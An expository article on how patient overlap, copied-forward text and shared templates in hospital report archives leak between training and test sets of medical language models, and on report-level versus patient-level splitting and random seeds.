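# Held-out test sets for medical language models trained on report archives: patient overlap, repeated templates and leakage

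## Report archives, held-out test sets and leakage

A held-out test set is a set of examples that developers keep out of all training and tuning and use only to measure the finished model. For medical language models, the examples are often clinical reports, such as a radiologist's account of a CT scan or a pathologist's account of a tissue sample. Hospitals store these reports in archives, some with millions of entries, and developers commonly draw training and test reports from the same archive. Reports in one archive are not independent of each other, because the same patients come back, authors copy text from earlier notes, and reports on different patients start from the same prewritten paragraphs. A test report can therefore closely resemble a training report, and the measured accuracy can be higher than the accuracy a hospital would get.

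### What an archive contains

Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, processed an entire archive of 2,186,982 radiology reports that the university hospital of the Technical University of Munich accumulated between 2010 and 2025. The reports are short, with a median length in the team's test samples of 92 words for ordinary X-rays and 177 for CT scans. Most radiology reports are still free narrative, and their format and vocabulary vary between institutions and between radiologists. Archives also contain incomplete entries. Of 1,000 entries the team drew at random, 21 had no report identifier, and a few others were only stubs.

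Radiology reports follow a fairly stable order. *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports*, a review of six sets of international guidelines, found that most recommend starting with the clinical information, followed by the relevant findings, an answer to the clinical question, a differential diagnosis (the conditions that could explain the findings) where needed, and a conclusion. Most also recommend including the technique and a comparison with earlier examinations. Radiologists usually call the three main parts the history, the findings and the impression. The findings describe the images organ by organ, and the impression sums up what they mean, often in a single line.

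An archive stores fields that describe each report alongside its text. *Investigating the impact of structured reporting on the linguistic standardization* (Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues, 2023) analysed 747,393 reports from University Hospital Basel, with fields that included scanner type, examination type, imaging protocol and date. Many archives also hold a patient identifier and the author's name. The fields matter for testing because developers can keep a patient's reports together only if something in the archive shows which reports belong to that patient.

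### Training, testing and leakage

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it general patterns from large text collections, typically by having it predict missing or following words, and needs no labels. Fine-tuning trains it further on a narrower task or source, such as reports labeled "fracture" or "no fracture". *Neu-RadBERT for Enhanced Diagnosis of Brain Injuries and Conditions* (2025) describes a typical example that starts with RadBERT, a family of models pretrained on millions of radiology reports from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers fine-tuned RadBERT with ten passes through a training set of reports labeled for brain abnormalities. As a baseline, they ran the original RadBERT on a test set of 200 reports.

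Developers normally divide the reports into a training set, a validation set and a test set. They use the training set to adjust the model's parameters and the validation set to compare settings, such as the number of passes through the training data. They keep whichever setting works best on the validation set, but its score there will be too high because some of its advantage will be luck. They therefore need a test set that they didn't use to choose the setting.

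The split unit is what developers keep together when they divide an archive into training and test sets. A report-level split assigns each report separately, so one patient's reports can end up in both sets. A patient-level split keeps all of a patient's reports in the same set. Developers can also split by author, time period or hospital. An external test set comes from an institution that supplied no training data.

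Botz and Sheikh (2020), in *Information leakage*, an entry in the radiology reference Radiopaedia, define leakage as the incomplete separation of the training, validation and testing datasets, and advise splitting the data at the start of a study. Report archives need a somewhat wider definition, because two sets can share a good deal of information without having any documents in common. Here, leakage means information that reaches the model from the test set, or from material tied to it, and that the model would not have in the use for which its performance is being estimated.

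In a hypothetical example, a 64-year-old woman has a chest CT in March. The report describes a 6 mm nodule in the right lung and an old fracture of the seventh left rib, and it recommends another scan in six months. She returns in September. The radiologist, who has the March report open, describes the nodule as unchanged, mentions the rib fracture and again recommends a follow-up scan. A report-level split puts the March report in the training set and the September report in the test set. A model trained to identify reports that recommend follow-up labels the September report correctly. It would get the same score whether it had learned to recognize a recommendation or had only learned to associate this nodule and rib fracture with the label "follow-up", which would be useless for other patients.

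Whether the March report counts as leakage depends on how the hospital will use the model. It is leakage if the hospital wants to know how well the model will do on patients it has never seen. If the hospital will train the model on its patients' old reports and run it on those same patients when they return, the model would have had the March report in actual use too, so the test represents that use fairly. The size of the inflation also depends on the intended use, because inflation is the amount by which the test score exceeds the model's accuracy in that use.

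### Returning patients

People who need one scan often need several. In *Exploring Named Entity Recognition Potential*, Kocaman, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected notes on 5,000 adults admitted to Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and found an average of 5.02 radiology notes per patient, with a median of 3 and a maximum of 88. Patients averaged 1.47 pathology reports and 21.16 progress notes (the running notes of the treating staff). The team undersampled radiology and pathology reports, so their true averages may be higher.

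The average number of reports per patient understates how connected the reports are. Patients with many reports contribute more of the archive, so a report drawn at random probably comes from one of them. In the Mount Sinai sample, the mean was 5.02 reports per patient and the standard deviation was 6.13. The patient behind a randomly drawn report therefore has, on average, about 12.5 reports (the mean plus the variance divided by the mean, or 5.02 + 6.13²/5.02), which is more than eleven besides the one drawn. If the test set is a small part of the archive and the split is at report level, most of those others will be in the training set.

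Public research datasets vary a good deal in how many reports they hold per patient. *CheXpert Plus* (2024), a collection of chest X-rays with their reports, has 187,711 reports from 64,725 patients, an average of 2.9 per patient. MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a Boston hospital, has 2,321,355 radiology notes from 237,427 patients, an average of nearly ten.

Reports on the same patient resemble each other because some findings, such as a healed rib fracture, persist, and because radiologists consult earlier reports. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched MIMIC-CXR, a public set of chest X-ray reports, for 18 keywords that can refer to an earlier examination, and found at least one in 76.3% of the reports. That figure probably overstates how many reports make real comparisons,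 because the most common keyword, "change", also appears in phrases like "bony change" that compare nothing. The less ambiguous keyword "unchanged" appeared in 28.5%.

### Text copied forward

Clinicians often write a new note by editing the last one. Cohen, Elhadad and Elhadad (2013), in *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora*, measured repetition in the notes of kidney patients at New York-Presbyterian Hospital. They aligned pairs of notes and calculated the share of words that matched a similar sequence in the other note. The average was 29% for two notes on the same patient, compared with 2.9% for notes of the same types on two different patients. Every patient in the collection had chronic kidney disease, so a common diagnosis could not explain the gap, and the team attributed it to copying and pasting. Some of the overlap might well remain if doctors typed every note afresh,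 since a patient's history and medication list change slowly. The overlap also varied widely. In about 37% of the same-patient pairs, at least 40% of the text matched, while the remaining pairs showed little repetition. Cohen and colleagues noted that such redundancy makes it harder to separate training and test sets cleanly.

The figure of 2.9% is good evidence that doctors' narrative notes on different people rarely share wording, but it does not measure how much two normal chest X-ray reports share. Cohen and colleagues compared only three kinds of mostly free-text note. They ignored template-based notes, which they called "redundant by construction", and their examples of such notes were radiology and laboratory reports.

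Later studies used different measures and have mostly found more duplication within a patient's record. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, counted a word as duplicate if it lay in a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. Across 104 million notes from Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia, 50.1% of all words were duplicates, and the share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. *CARE* (2026), a paper on summarising medical records, compared whole sentences and found that 19.9% repeated or nearly repeated an earlier sentence from the same hospital admission. Of 500 admissions, 484 had at least one such repetition.

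Neither measurement separates copying from templates, because a doctor who inserts the same template on Monday and Tuesday also produces a run of ten identical words. Steinkamp and colleagues found that 45.9% of the duplicate text came from a different author's note, and they acknowledge that shared templates may account for part of it. Some hospital software logs where text came from, which makes it possible to tell the two apart. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact*, used such logs for 60,127 progress notes from one intensive care unit. In resident physicians' notes, 50% of the text was pasted from elsewhere in the chart, 34% came from templates and other automatic insertions, and 16% was typed or dictated. Senior physicians pasted less (17%) and relied more on templates (57%).

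Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, combined logs of this kind with a simple rule for text that the logs miss. The rule counts a passage as template if it occurs in more than five patients' notes, and as copied if it recurs within one patient's notes. The method removed 47.3% of all characters from 435,797 notes on 1,000 patients at Stanford. Of the characters it flagged, 77% were copied, another 3% were both copied and templated, and the remaining fifth or so were template text alone. Copied text was most common in progress notes, at 37%, and template text was most common in patient instructions, at 62%.

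None of these studies gives a separate figure for copying in radiology or pathology reports, so the 50% from Penn Medicine should not be applied to a radiology archive. Radiologists do have tools for copying. Cho, Kovacs and Trambert (2014), in *Improved Reporting Efficiency and Accuracy from Field Pre-Population in Templated Reports*, surveyed 22 radiologists and residents about reporting software with a "copy findings" function, which copies the findings of a previous examination into the current report. Of those who used the function, 83% said that it saved time. The survey did not ask how much text they copied.

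### Templates that different patients share

A template is prewritten text that authors reuse across reports, often for normal findings. Reports on different patients can therefore share the same wording, and a patient-level split doesn't stop that wording from appearing in both the training and test sets.

Something close to a natural experiment began in Basel in January 2016, when two divisions of the radiology department switched from free text to templates, many with the normal findings already filled in. The musculoskeletal division continued as before, as neuroradiology mostly did. Vosshenrich and colleagues converted each report into a list of 20 numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists, reduced these to points on a plane, and measured how widely the points for each type of examination scattered. In the two divisions that switched, the average scatter fell by 27.4% between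 2014 and 2019. For one examination of the leg arteries it fell from 15.2 to 1.8, so those reports had become almost interchangeable. Scatter barely changed for head CT reports, which were still in free text (33.2 to 33.1). The effect was not uniform, since reports on upright chest X-rays showed no change. The two divisions adopted rules against vague wording at the same time, so templates may not explain the whole decrease. Scatter on a plane also cannot be converted into a percentage of shared words.

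In the MIMIC-IV radiology notes, 1.46% of full reports are exact duplicates, compared with 32.9% of impressions. These percentages count every copy after the first, so 100 reports with the same impression would add 99 duplicates. The low figure for full reports does not rule out many near-duplicates, which differ only in small details such as a date or measurement. Finding those requires approximate matching.

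The findings sections fall in between. *Guidance in Radiology Report Summarization* (2023) reports that 11.9% of 122,500 training reports in MIMIC-CXR have a findings section that occurs word for word more than once. This percentage counts every report in each matching group, including the first, so it is not directly comparable with the MIMIC-IV figures. Some identical findings sections are paired with different impressions. A model trained to write impressions from findings may then produce whichever impression was most frequent, and the paper warns that it will become insensitive to small differences in the findings.

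Impressions repeat so often because so many of them report that nothing is wrong. *Evaluation of Language Models in the Medical Context Under Resource-Constrained Settings* (2024) extracted the most relevant section, usually the impression, from each report in a MIMIC-CXR sample, and removing duplicates cut 75,029 texts to 57,711. A single sentence, "No acute cardiopulmonary process.", made up 7.88% of the sample, so a program that always printed it would match about one text in thirteen exactly. Not all of this repetition comes from stored templates. In Basel, radiologists kept dictating their impressions in prose after the switch, and a radiologist can repeat a familiar phrase from habit. Either way, the test set contains answers that the model has seen many times in training, attached to other patients.

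### What to hold out

There are three main positions on how to build a test set from such an archive. The first is to hold out individual reports at random, so that the test set has the same mix of patients and phrasing as the archive in which the model will work. The second is to hold out whole patients, or other groups such as authors, time periods or hospitals, so that the score measures performance on people and places absent from the training data. The third is to hold out templates, so that no test report shares its prewritten text with a training report, on the grounds that a model should get no credit for recognising stock wording.

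## Holding out reports by seeded random draw

In the simplest design, developers list every report that meets their criteria, such as all chest CT reports since 2015, and remove the ones they used in training, matching them by report identifier. A random generator then picks a test set of, say, 500 from the rest. The developers record the random seed (the number that started the generator) so that anyone with the same list can repeat the draw. Developers who have not trained a model yet use the same kind of draw to divide their labeled reports into training and test sets. The method needs no patient identifiers and no judgment about which reports are too alike. *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026), a paper on software for splitting data, still describes random splitting as the default in machine learning.

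### The case for drawing single reports

The best argument for the design comes from survey sampling. Suppose that the model is finished and that N eligible reports remain after the exclusions. Let cᵢ be 1 if the model gets report i right and 0 if it gets it wrong. Its accuracy on the whole list is

A = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

If every report has the same chance of selection, accuracy on the test set is an unbiased estimate of A. This is true even if the test reports are not independent of the training reports, for example because every report on the list comes from a patient in the training set.

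Sometimes A is what a hospital wants to know. It might label 5,000 of its two million old reports by hand, train a model on those and use the model to label the rest. Those remaining reports contain returning patients and familiar templates in the same proportions as the random test set, so a test set without them would probably underestimate how well the model does this job.

More often the hospital wants to know how the model will do on reports not yet written. Defenders of report-level splits argue that the single report is still the right unit, because the model will handle single reports. *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events* (Katz, Dhankar and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for models that flag primary care notes for human review when they describe harm from a medicine. The team used a seeded draw to split 1,085 labeled notes from Manitoba into 868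 for training and 217 for testing. They reasoned that splitting by note "matches the deployment unit of analysis", because they had selected notes individually and wanted to classify each one.

This is a good reason to score the model note by note, but a weaker reason to split the data that way, because the model may have trained on other notes from a test patient, which can affect its score. Splitting by note made little difference in Manitoba, where the 1,085 notes came from 998 patients. Only 18 patients had notes in both sets, and the scores barely changed when the team excluded those patients' test notes. An archive with five reports per patient would have far more overlap. Katz and colleagues concede that a patient-level split would be the "methodologically cleanest choice" for larger collections.

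Defenders of a random draw can answer that patients return in real use too, so the overlap belongs in the test. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argued in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* that a split should imitate the intended use, which for diagnosis usually means new patients. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), two of that paper's reviewers responded in separate sections and Saeb's team replied. Varoquaux, one of the reviewers, agreed, but would put a person in both the training and test sets if the model may use that person's past data.

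A random draw does not reproduce that situation exactly. If a patient has five reports, one picked at random has, on average, two earlier ones and two later ones, and a report-level split can put all four in the training set. In actual use, the model could have trained only on the earlier ones. In their reply, Saeb's team also objected that a random split lets a model use later records to judge earlier ones.

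The argument from real use is stronger for templates. Most of next year's reports will probably reuse this year's templates, so a hospital has good reason to want them in the test set at their usual frequency. This reasoning no longer holds when a department changes how it reports, as two divisions in Basel did in 2016.

Defenders also point out that labeled reports are expensive and that a report-level draw can use all of them. A patient-level split can too, if developers make it at the start. Reports are wasted when developers have already drawn a training set report by report and must then exclude every patient in it from the test set. If they trained on a random half of the archive, a patient with five reports has only a 1 in 32 chance of having none in the training set. The remaining test pool would be mostly people with one or two reports, who are probably healthier than the patients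 who account for most of the archive.

### The RRG24 exchange

Organizers of public datasets face the same choice and do not always explain it. RRG24 was a 2024 competition to write the findings and impression sections of chest X-ray reports from the images. Xu, Chen and colleagues combined five public collections for it (*Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation*, 2024). The training set had 344,394 findings sections, the validation set 8,839, a public test set 2,692 and a hidden test set 1,063.

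The data were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. In *Split by patient and not study?*, a user there called sthyland pointed out that many patients in PadChest, one of the five collections, had examinations in both the training and validation sets. The user inferred that some were also in the test set, and asked the organizers to change the split so that each patient was in only one part.

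A maintainer from Stanford replied, "Unfortunately we did not decide to split per patient." The maintainer added that all the PadChest reports should be in the training and validation sets, with none in the test set. The maintainer also offered to publish a patient-level version if the user made one, but the competition would keep using the existing version.

The maintainer's reply does not justify report-level splitting, because it gives no reason for it. One practical reason may have been that a new split in the middle of the competition would have made earlier and later entries hard to compare. If the maintainer was right about PadChest, its shared patients could not have inflated the final scores. They could still have misled teams that used the validation set to choose settings, because a model that had memorized patients would have had an advantage there. The overview paper does not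 state the split unit, so it is unclear whether patients from the other collections were in both the training and test sets.

### What a seed fixes

A software random number generator computes a sequence of numbers from the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The drawing program uses that sequence to pick positions in a list. If a seed gives positions 17, 404 and 2,951, it will give those positions for any list of the same length, whichever reports are there.

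The draw therefore depends on row order. Unless the query sorts the reports, a database may return them in a different order tomorrow, and position 17 will then hold another report. An archive also grows every day, so the same query returns a longer list a month later, and the same seed picks a mostly different test set. The draw can also change with the software, because NumPy, a widely used Python library, has an older and a newer random generator that give different draws from the same seed.

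Developers should save the identifiers of the reports they drew as well as the seed. They should also save each report's text, or a checksum of it, because a hospital can amend a report without changing its identifier. The saved identifiers define the test set. The seed and the original list of eligible reports together let an outsider check that the test set came from a random draw.

Another method assigns each report by its identifier instead of its position in a list. A program runs the identifier through a hash function, which turns it into a number that looks random, and puts the report in the test set if the number falls below a cutoff. Adding or reordering reports then does not move any existing report from one set to the other.

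People rarely choose seeds at random. *Random Number Generators and Seeding for Differential Privacy* (2023) cites studies in which 0, 1, 42 and 1234 were especially popular. The sample code in *Common pitfalls*, from the manual for the standard machine learning library scikit-learn, also uses 42. The 2023 paper recommends letting the computer generate a seed from its own source of randomness and then recording it. A popular seed does no harm to a test set as long as the developers chose it before they saw any scores.

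A plain random draw can also skew the proportion of each class by chance. Of Katz and colleagues' 1,085 notes, 355 described harm from a medicine. A plain draw of 217 notes would have included 71 of these on average, but could easily have included anywhere from 59 to 83. The team instead used a stratified draw, which samples each class separately, and got 71. Developers can stratify by examination type or year in the same way. Stratifying keeps the proportions steady but doesn't make the test set any less similar to the training set. In Larson and Shah's experiments on five general text collections, scores on stratified and plain random splits differed by at most 0.5 percentage points.

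### What exclusion by identifier misses

Removing the training reports by identifier guarantees that no identifier is in both sets, but the same text can still be in both if it has more than one identifier. This happens in archives for ordinary reasons. A radiologist who notices something after signing a report may write an addendum, which some systems store as a separate entry that repeats the original. A correction can create an amended version with a new identifier and only one word changed. A hospital may reissue old reports under new identifiers when it changes software. A radiologist who reads a chest CT and an abdominal CT together may file the same text under both examinations.

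Suppose the first version of a report puts an old rib fracture on the wrong side, and this version is in the training set. The corrected version has a different identifier, so the exclusion doesn't remove it and it can end up in the test set. This is worse than ordinary patient overlap because the two texts are versions of the same report. The argument from real use doesn't justify it either, since the hospital already has a label for that report and doesn't need one from a model.

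Some entries have no identifier to match. If the rate in the Munich sample, 21 in 1,000, holds for that whole archive, exclusion by identifier would fail for about 46,000 entries. Developers can prevent most of these failures by grouping all versions that share an examination number and treating each group as one report. They have to find the remaining copies by comparing the texts.

Excluding items one by one has the same limits for images. In *MAIRA at RRG24*, Srivastav, Ranjit and colleagues (2024) trained the image-reading part of their competition entry on public X-ray collections after removing the images in the RRG24 validation and test sets. This would not have kept out other X-rays of the same patients.

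### Seeds for drawing and seeds for training

Model training also uses random numbers. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, explains that a training seed typically determines a neural network's starting parameters and can affect the order in which it processes the training examples. Two runs with different training seeds can produce different models from identical data. The seed that draws the test set determines which reports developers score the model on, so they should report it separately from the training seed.

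Katz and colleagues ran each model with five seeds and scored every run on the same 217 test notes. One model's F1-score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 49% to 67%. That spread measures how unstable the training was. To estimate how much the choice of test notes mattered, they used a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test set and recalculates the score.

Fixing the training seed does not guarantee that someone else will get the same model. Bethard notes that TensorFlow, a library for training neural networks, has a history of giving different results from the same seed, especially on graphics processors. Of 85 language processing papers that Bethard reviewed, 24 nevertheless relied on a single fixed training seed. Bethard considers it safe to try several training seeds and keep the one that does best on validation data, because the test set plays no part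 in that choice, but this reason does not apply to trying several seeds for drawing the test set.

### One split, one estimate

A model's score on a randomly drawn test set depends partly on luck. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, the standard error on 200 randomly drawn reports is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points, so any score between 86% and 94% would be ordinary. A developer who draws ten such test sets from a large archive and reports only the best score can expect it to be about 93%, even though the model is no better. Readers can repeat the published draw exactly, but they cannot tell from the seed that it was selected, so developers should fix the seed and save the list of test reports before they score anything.

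Developers can legitimately use many seeds if they split the data, train a new model and test it with each seed, then report all the scores or their average. Varoquaux explains that this estimates the expected error over many possible training sets. The result therefore describes the training method more than any one finished model. Varoquaux also recommends test sets of 10% to 20% of the data, because very small ones give poor estimates of error. Each repetition needs another training run, which can take a lot of computing for a large model.

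Averaging scores over many random splits reduces the effect of a lucky draw, but it doesn't correct for leakage. If every split puts reports from the same patients in both the training and test sets, the average over a hundred splits will be inflated about as much as the score from one.

### Random and standard splits in language processing

Researchers in language processing have argued about random splits since 2019, using news and other general text rather than medical reports. Many of their datasets come with a standard split, a fixed division that every team uses. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, suspected that researchers were choosing systems that happened to suit one test set. They retrained six programs that label words by part of speech, using twenty random splits of the same *Wall Street Journal* text. Most of the published ranking held up,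 but the Stanford tagger, which significantly outperformed LAPOS on the standard split, did so on only one of the twenty random splits. Gorman and Bedrick recommended using random splits to compare systems.

Their evidence supports the ranking of the systems more than the accuracy figures. Accuracy was slightly higher on the random splits, and their explanation applies directly to report archives. They had split the text by sentence, so sentences from one article could appear in both the training and test sets. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurred fifteen times in a single training article and only once in the test set. A random split by sentence would rarely distribute a word so unevenly.

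Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, compared scores on random splits with scores on new samples, such as text from another news agency or a later year. Across seven tasks, the random splits were always too optimistic. In one task, which was to detect whether two neighboring words had been swapped, the model made about 80% fewer errors than random guessing on random splits but only 45% fewer on new text. The team also tested adversarial splits, which make the test set as different as possible from the training set. These came closer to the results on new samples overall but were still too optimistic in four of the seven tasks. The team's first choice was to collect several independent test sets.

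Later work has not settled the matter. Szymański and Gorman (2020) proposed comparing systems on several datasets by cross-validation, which splits the data repeatedly so that each example is in the test set once. Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, favored random splits after testing programs that divide words into meaningful parts in 19 languages. When they set aside a random part of the data as a new sample, scores from random splits predicted performance on it well, but scores from adversarial splits were much too low.

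That result is compatible with Søgaard's. A random split should predict performance on another random sample of the same data, whereas Søgaard and colleagues took their new samples from other sources or later dates. Liu and Dorr had also first removed duplicates, which report archives still contain. They kept each word only once because a program could otherwise copy the answer for a word from the training data.

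Adversarial splits have a weakness too, because their results depend heavily on how developers make them. On one collection of film-review sentences, Larson and Shah found that accuracy fell by 0 to 29 percentage points, depending on the method. A random draw at least estimates a definite quantity, the accuracy A on the listed reports.

### Repeatable draws and independent ones

Critics of the design object that a seed makes the split repeatable but doesn't make the test set independent of the training set. Anyone can recreate the split, but it will still have the same patients and the same copied sentences in both sets. Developers can also get repeatability without drawing single reports. *Proper data partitioning process*, part of a scoring guide for research that computes numerical features from medical images, recommends using a fixed seed and a stratified draw of patients rather than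 scans.

Larson and Shah's experiments suggest that a random draw does little to separate test documents from training documents. Using scanned pages from a general document collection, they built splits that deliberately put the closest match to every test document in the training set, then fine-tuned two models. Accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of the result on a random split, so the random split was about as easy as one designed to leak.

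Little, the other reviewer in the exchange with Saeb's team, replies that one person's records can be similar without being dependent. In Little's model, each person's records cluster around different values, but every record is still an independent draw from the same mix of people. A random split then gives the training and test sets the same distribution. A split by person does not, so a model may do badly only because the training data lacked part of the pattern. Little supports this with voice recordings from a study of Parkinson's disease, where successive recordings of one person were almost uncorrelated. Little advises trying both splits and, if the scores differ, finding out why. Saeb's team were unpersuaded and answered that a random split of a small study would let a model "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses.

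Little's argument is hard to apply to report archives. Radiologists read earlier reports and sometimes copy from them, so earlier reports directly influence later ones. Little's model also applies only if future records come from the same people as the training records, which is the point in dispute.

The survey argument is a better defense of random draws because it doesn't assume that reports are independent. If a hospital is using the model to label the rest of its own archive, a random draw gives a sound estimate of performance, because the remaining reports overlap with the training patients about as much as the test reports do. For next year's reports, the estimate's accuracy depends on how many will be on patients from the training set. Developers can gauge this by comparing the share of test reports on such patients with the share among the hospital's newest reports. If the shares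 are 90% and 60%, and the model does better on patients it has trained on, the test score is too high an estimate for next year's reports.

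## Holding out patients, authors, time periods and hospitals

Developers can split an archive by patient to test a model on people whose reports were not in its training data. *Synoptic reporting by summarizing cancer pathology reports using large language models*, a Mayo Clinic study, used 80% of its data for training and 20% for testing, with no patient in both sets, to develop models that could handle variation in reports between patients. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026), a proposal for documenting clinical language models, includes a check that no patient identifier appears in more than one part of the split.

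The argument for this extra work is that a model can do well on patients whose reports were in its training data for reasons that won't help with new patients.

### What a model gains from a familiar patient

Findings that persist from visit to visit can together identify a patient. If a woman had a mastectomy in 2011, every later chest CT report includes it in her history, and a 14 mm adrenal nodule may stay the same size for a decade. Each detail is common enough, but very few people in an archive have the mastectomy, the nodule and a horseshoe kidney.

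Recognizing a patient helps a model predict the label because labels often stay the same. Once a patient has had treatment for lung cancer, "after treatment" is the right label for nearly every later scan. If 90% of returning patients keep their old label, a model that only recognizes patients and repeats their old labels will score 90% on them, but it can only guess on new patients.

Text alone can be enough to identify a patient fairly well. *Comparing representations of long clinical texts for the task of patient note-identification* (Alsaidi, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) tested this with one randomly chosen physician's note from each of 6,174 intensive care patients in Boston. The study paired each note once with the rest of that patient's notes and once with another patient's notes. The best program correctly judged whether the note and the record belonged together in 90% of cases,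 compared with 50% for guessing. On French notes about kidney patients at Necker hospital, it was correct in 83% of cases. The notes contained no names but were long, averaging more than 1,800 tokens (words or parts of words) in Boston. A 90-word X-ray report is probably harder to match to its patient, and a model with some other task would have to pick up the same cues without being trained to look for them.

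Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, showed that a language model can store facts about individual patients. They further pretrained a nine-billion-parameter model on 378,035 notes from 26,948 primary care patients. They then gave it details about a patient, had it write a note, and checked whether the note disclosed any of six sensitive diagnoses, such as HIV. For each diagnosis, they compared 200 patients from the training data with 200 others of similar age, sex and number of notes.

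When the prompt held only demographic details, the model performed the same on patients it had trained on and patients it had not. When the prompt held the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, provider and practice, the average AUROC was 0.739 for the training patients and 0.516 for the others, which is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) Copying text forward from one note to the next probably helped the model memorize. Of the memorized passages that were both clinically revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% occurred in several of that patient's notes.

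This was a privacy study of one model, and the notes still contained names and dates. A report classifier usually works from the clinical text of a new report, so its gain from training on the same patient's other reports could be quite different.

A model can also learn a false association from a few patients with many reports. Cohen, Aviram and colleagues (2014), in *Redundancy-Aware Topic Modeling for Patient Record Notes*, worked with 8,557 notes on 1,247 kidney patients. A handful of patients with unusually many notes happened to have both breast cancer and glaucoma, which are unrelated. An ordinary topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, then placed "glaucoma" among the leading words of its breast cancer topic. With a report-level split, this mistake would improve the model's score, because the test set would contain more notes on the same few patients. The team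 instead tested on one note from each of 250 patients who were not in the training data.

### How often a report-level split shares patients

Suppose that a report-level split sends each report to training with probability p, independently of the rest. Take a test report whose patient has n reports in the data. Each of the other n − 1 reports misses the training set with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^(n − 1). The chance that at least one is in training is therefore

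1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1)

With an 80% training share, this is 80% for a patient with two reports and 99.8% for a patient with five.

| Patient's reports (n) | p = 80% | p = 50% | p = 10% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 96% | 75% | 19% | 2% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 93.8% | 34.4% | 3.9% |
| 10 | >99.9% | 99.8% | 61.3% | 8.6% |

Drawing an exact number of reports, instead of deciding on each one separately, barely changes these figures in a large archive.

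Here, n counts only the reports that developers split. If a team labels 5,000 random reports from an archive of two million and splits those, most patients in the sample will have only one report in it, even if each has ten in the archive. Overlap becomes severe when developers use every available report, or when they select reports on a disease whose patients come back often.

Patients with many reports also raise the overall share of test reports whose patient appears in training. If half of an archive's patients have one report and half have five, the second half account for five-sixths of the reports. With 80% of the reports used for training, about 83% of the test reports would have a patient in training, even though half of the patients have only one report and cannot appear in both sets.

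*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) gives a real example from images rather than reports. A public collection of brain tumor scans has 3,064 slices from 233 patients, about 13 each. The team examined a dataset that reuses some of these slices and has 1,600 test images. They could trace 201 of the test images to the original collection, and 192 of those (95.5%) had another slice from the same patient in training. In a second dataset, every traceable test image did. For 13 slices per patient, the formula gives nearly 100% at any ordinary training share. The first dataset's figure may be slightly lower because the dataset left out some slices, or because the team couldn't trace every training image.

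### Making a patient-level split

The procedure has four steps, and their order matters.

1. Build a table that links every record number in the archive to one key per person. Include old numbers and any that came from a hospital or clinic that joined the network later.
2. Assign each person to training or testing, by a keyed hash or a seeded draw.
3. Send every report to its patient's side. Only then cut reports into segments, form pairs or pick examples for prompts.
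4. Check that no key is on both sides. Repeat the check with name and date of birth, which can catch a person who has two keys.

A keyed hash works like the hash of report identifiers in a report-level split, except that the program hashes the person's key together with a secret value. Without the secret, anyone who knew the method could hash all ten million seven-digit record numbers and work out which patients are in the test set. A hash also automatically assigns each new patient to a side of the split, whereas with a seeded draw, patients who arrive later need another draw.

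Step 3 is easy to get wrong. *A Vision-language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology* (2026) assigned patients before building pairs of cases and questions about them, and took both cases in a pair from the same side of the split. *Prompting is not enough* (2026) used a language model to rate 21 recordings of pediatric consultations, including two recordings from each of two patients. The prompts included labeled examples from other recordings, but the selection rule excluded only the recording being rated. For 3 of the 21, the prompt could therefore include examples from another recording of the same patient.

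The same audit found a less obvious leak. The team had trained a second model on the first model's stored predictions. In 3 of 19 test rounds, the prompts used to generate other patients' predictions had included labeled examples from the test patient. The second model's training data therefore held information about the test patient, even though it contained no predictions for that patient.

Ülgen, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Processing-Based Triage of Superficial Soft Tissue Ultrasound Reports*, split 394 Turkish reports by patient. They took the patient identifier from the number at the start of each report's filename, divided the patients 80/10/10 at random, and confirmed that no identifier appeared in more than one part. This keeps patients separate only if the number identifies the patient and not the examination. They also ran an ordinary stratified split, which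 also gave 315, 39 and 40 reports. The identical counts suggest that hardly any patients had more than one report, in which case the two splits were nearly the same test.

### When patient identifiers are wrong or missing

The check in step 4 compares identifiers, so it can miss a person who has two record numbers and appears on both sides of the split. Duplicate records usually arise when a clerk registers a returning patient as new. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that duplicates occur in about 5% to 10% of hospital electronic records. The rate varies widely between places. Mutemaringa, Heekes and colleagues (2022) report in *Record linkage for Routinely Collected Health Data* that duplicates in a South African provincial index fell from about 16.8% in 2015 to 9.6% in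 2020. In *Assessing the impact of privacy-preserving record linkage on record overlap*, Marsolo, Kiernan and colleagues (2022) compared 61 US data sources and found internal duplicate rates of 1% or less in 43 of them.

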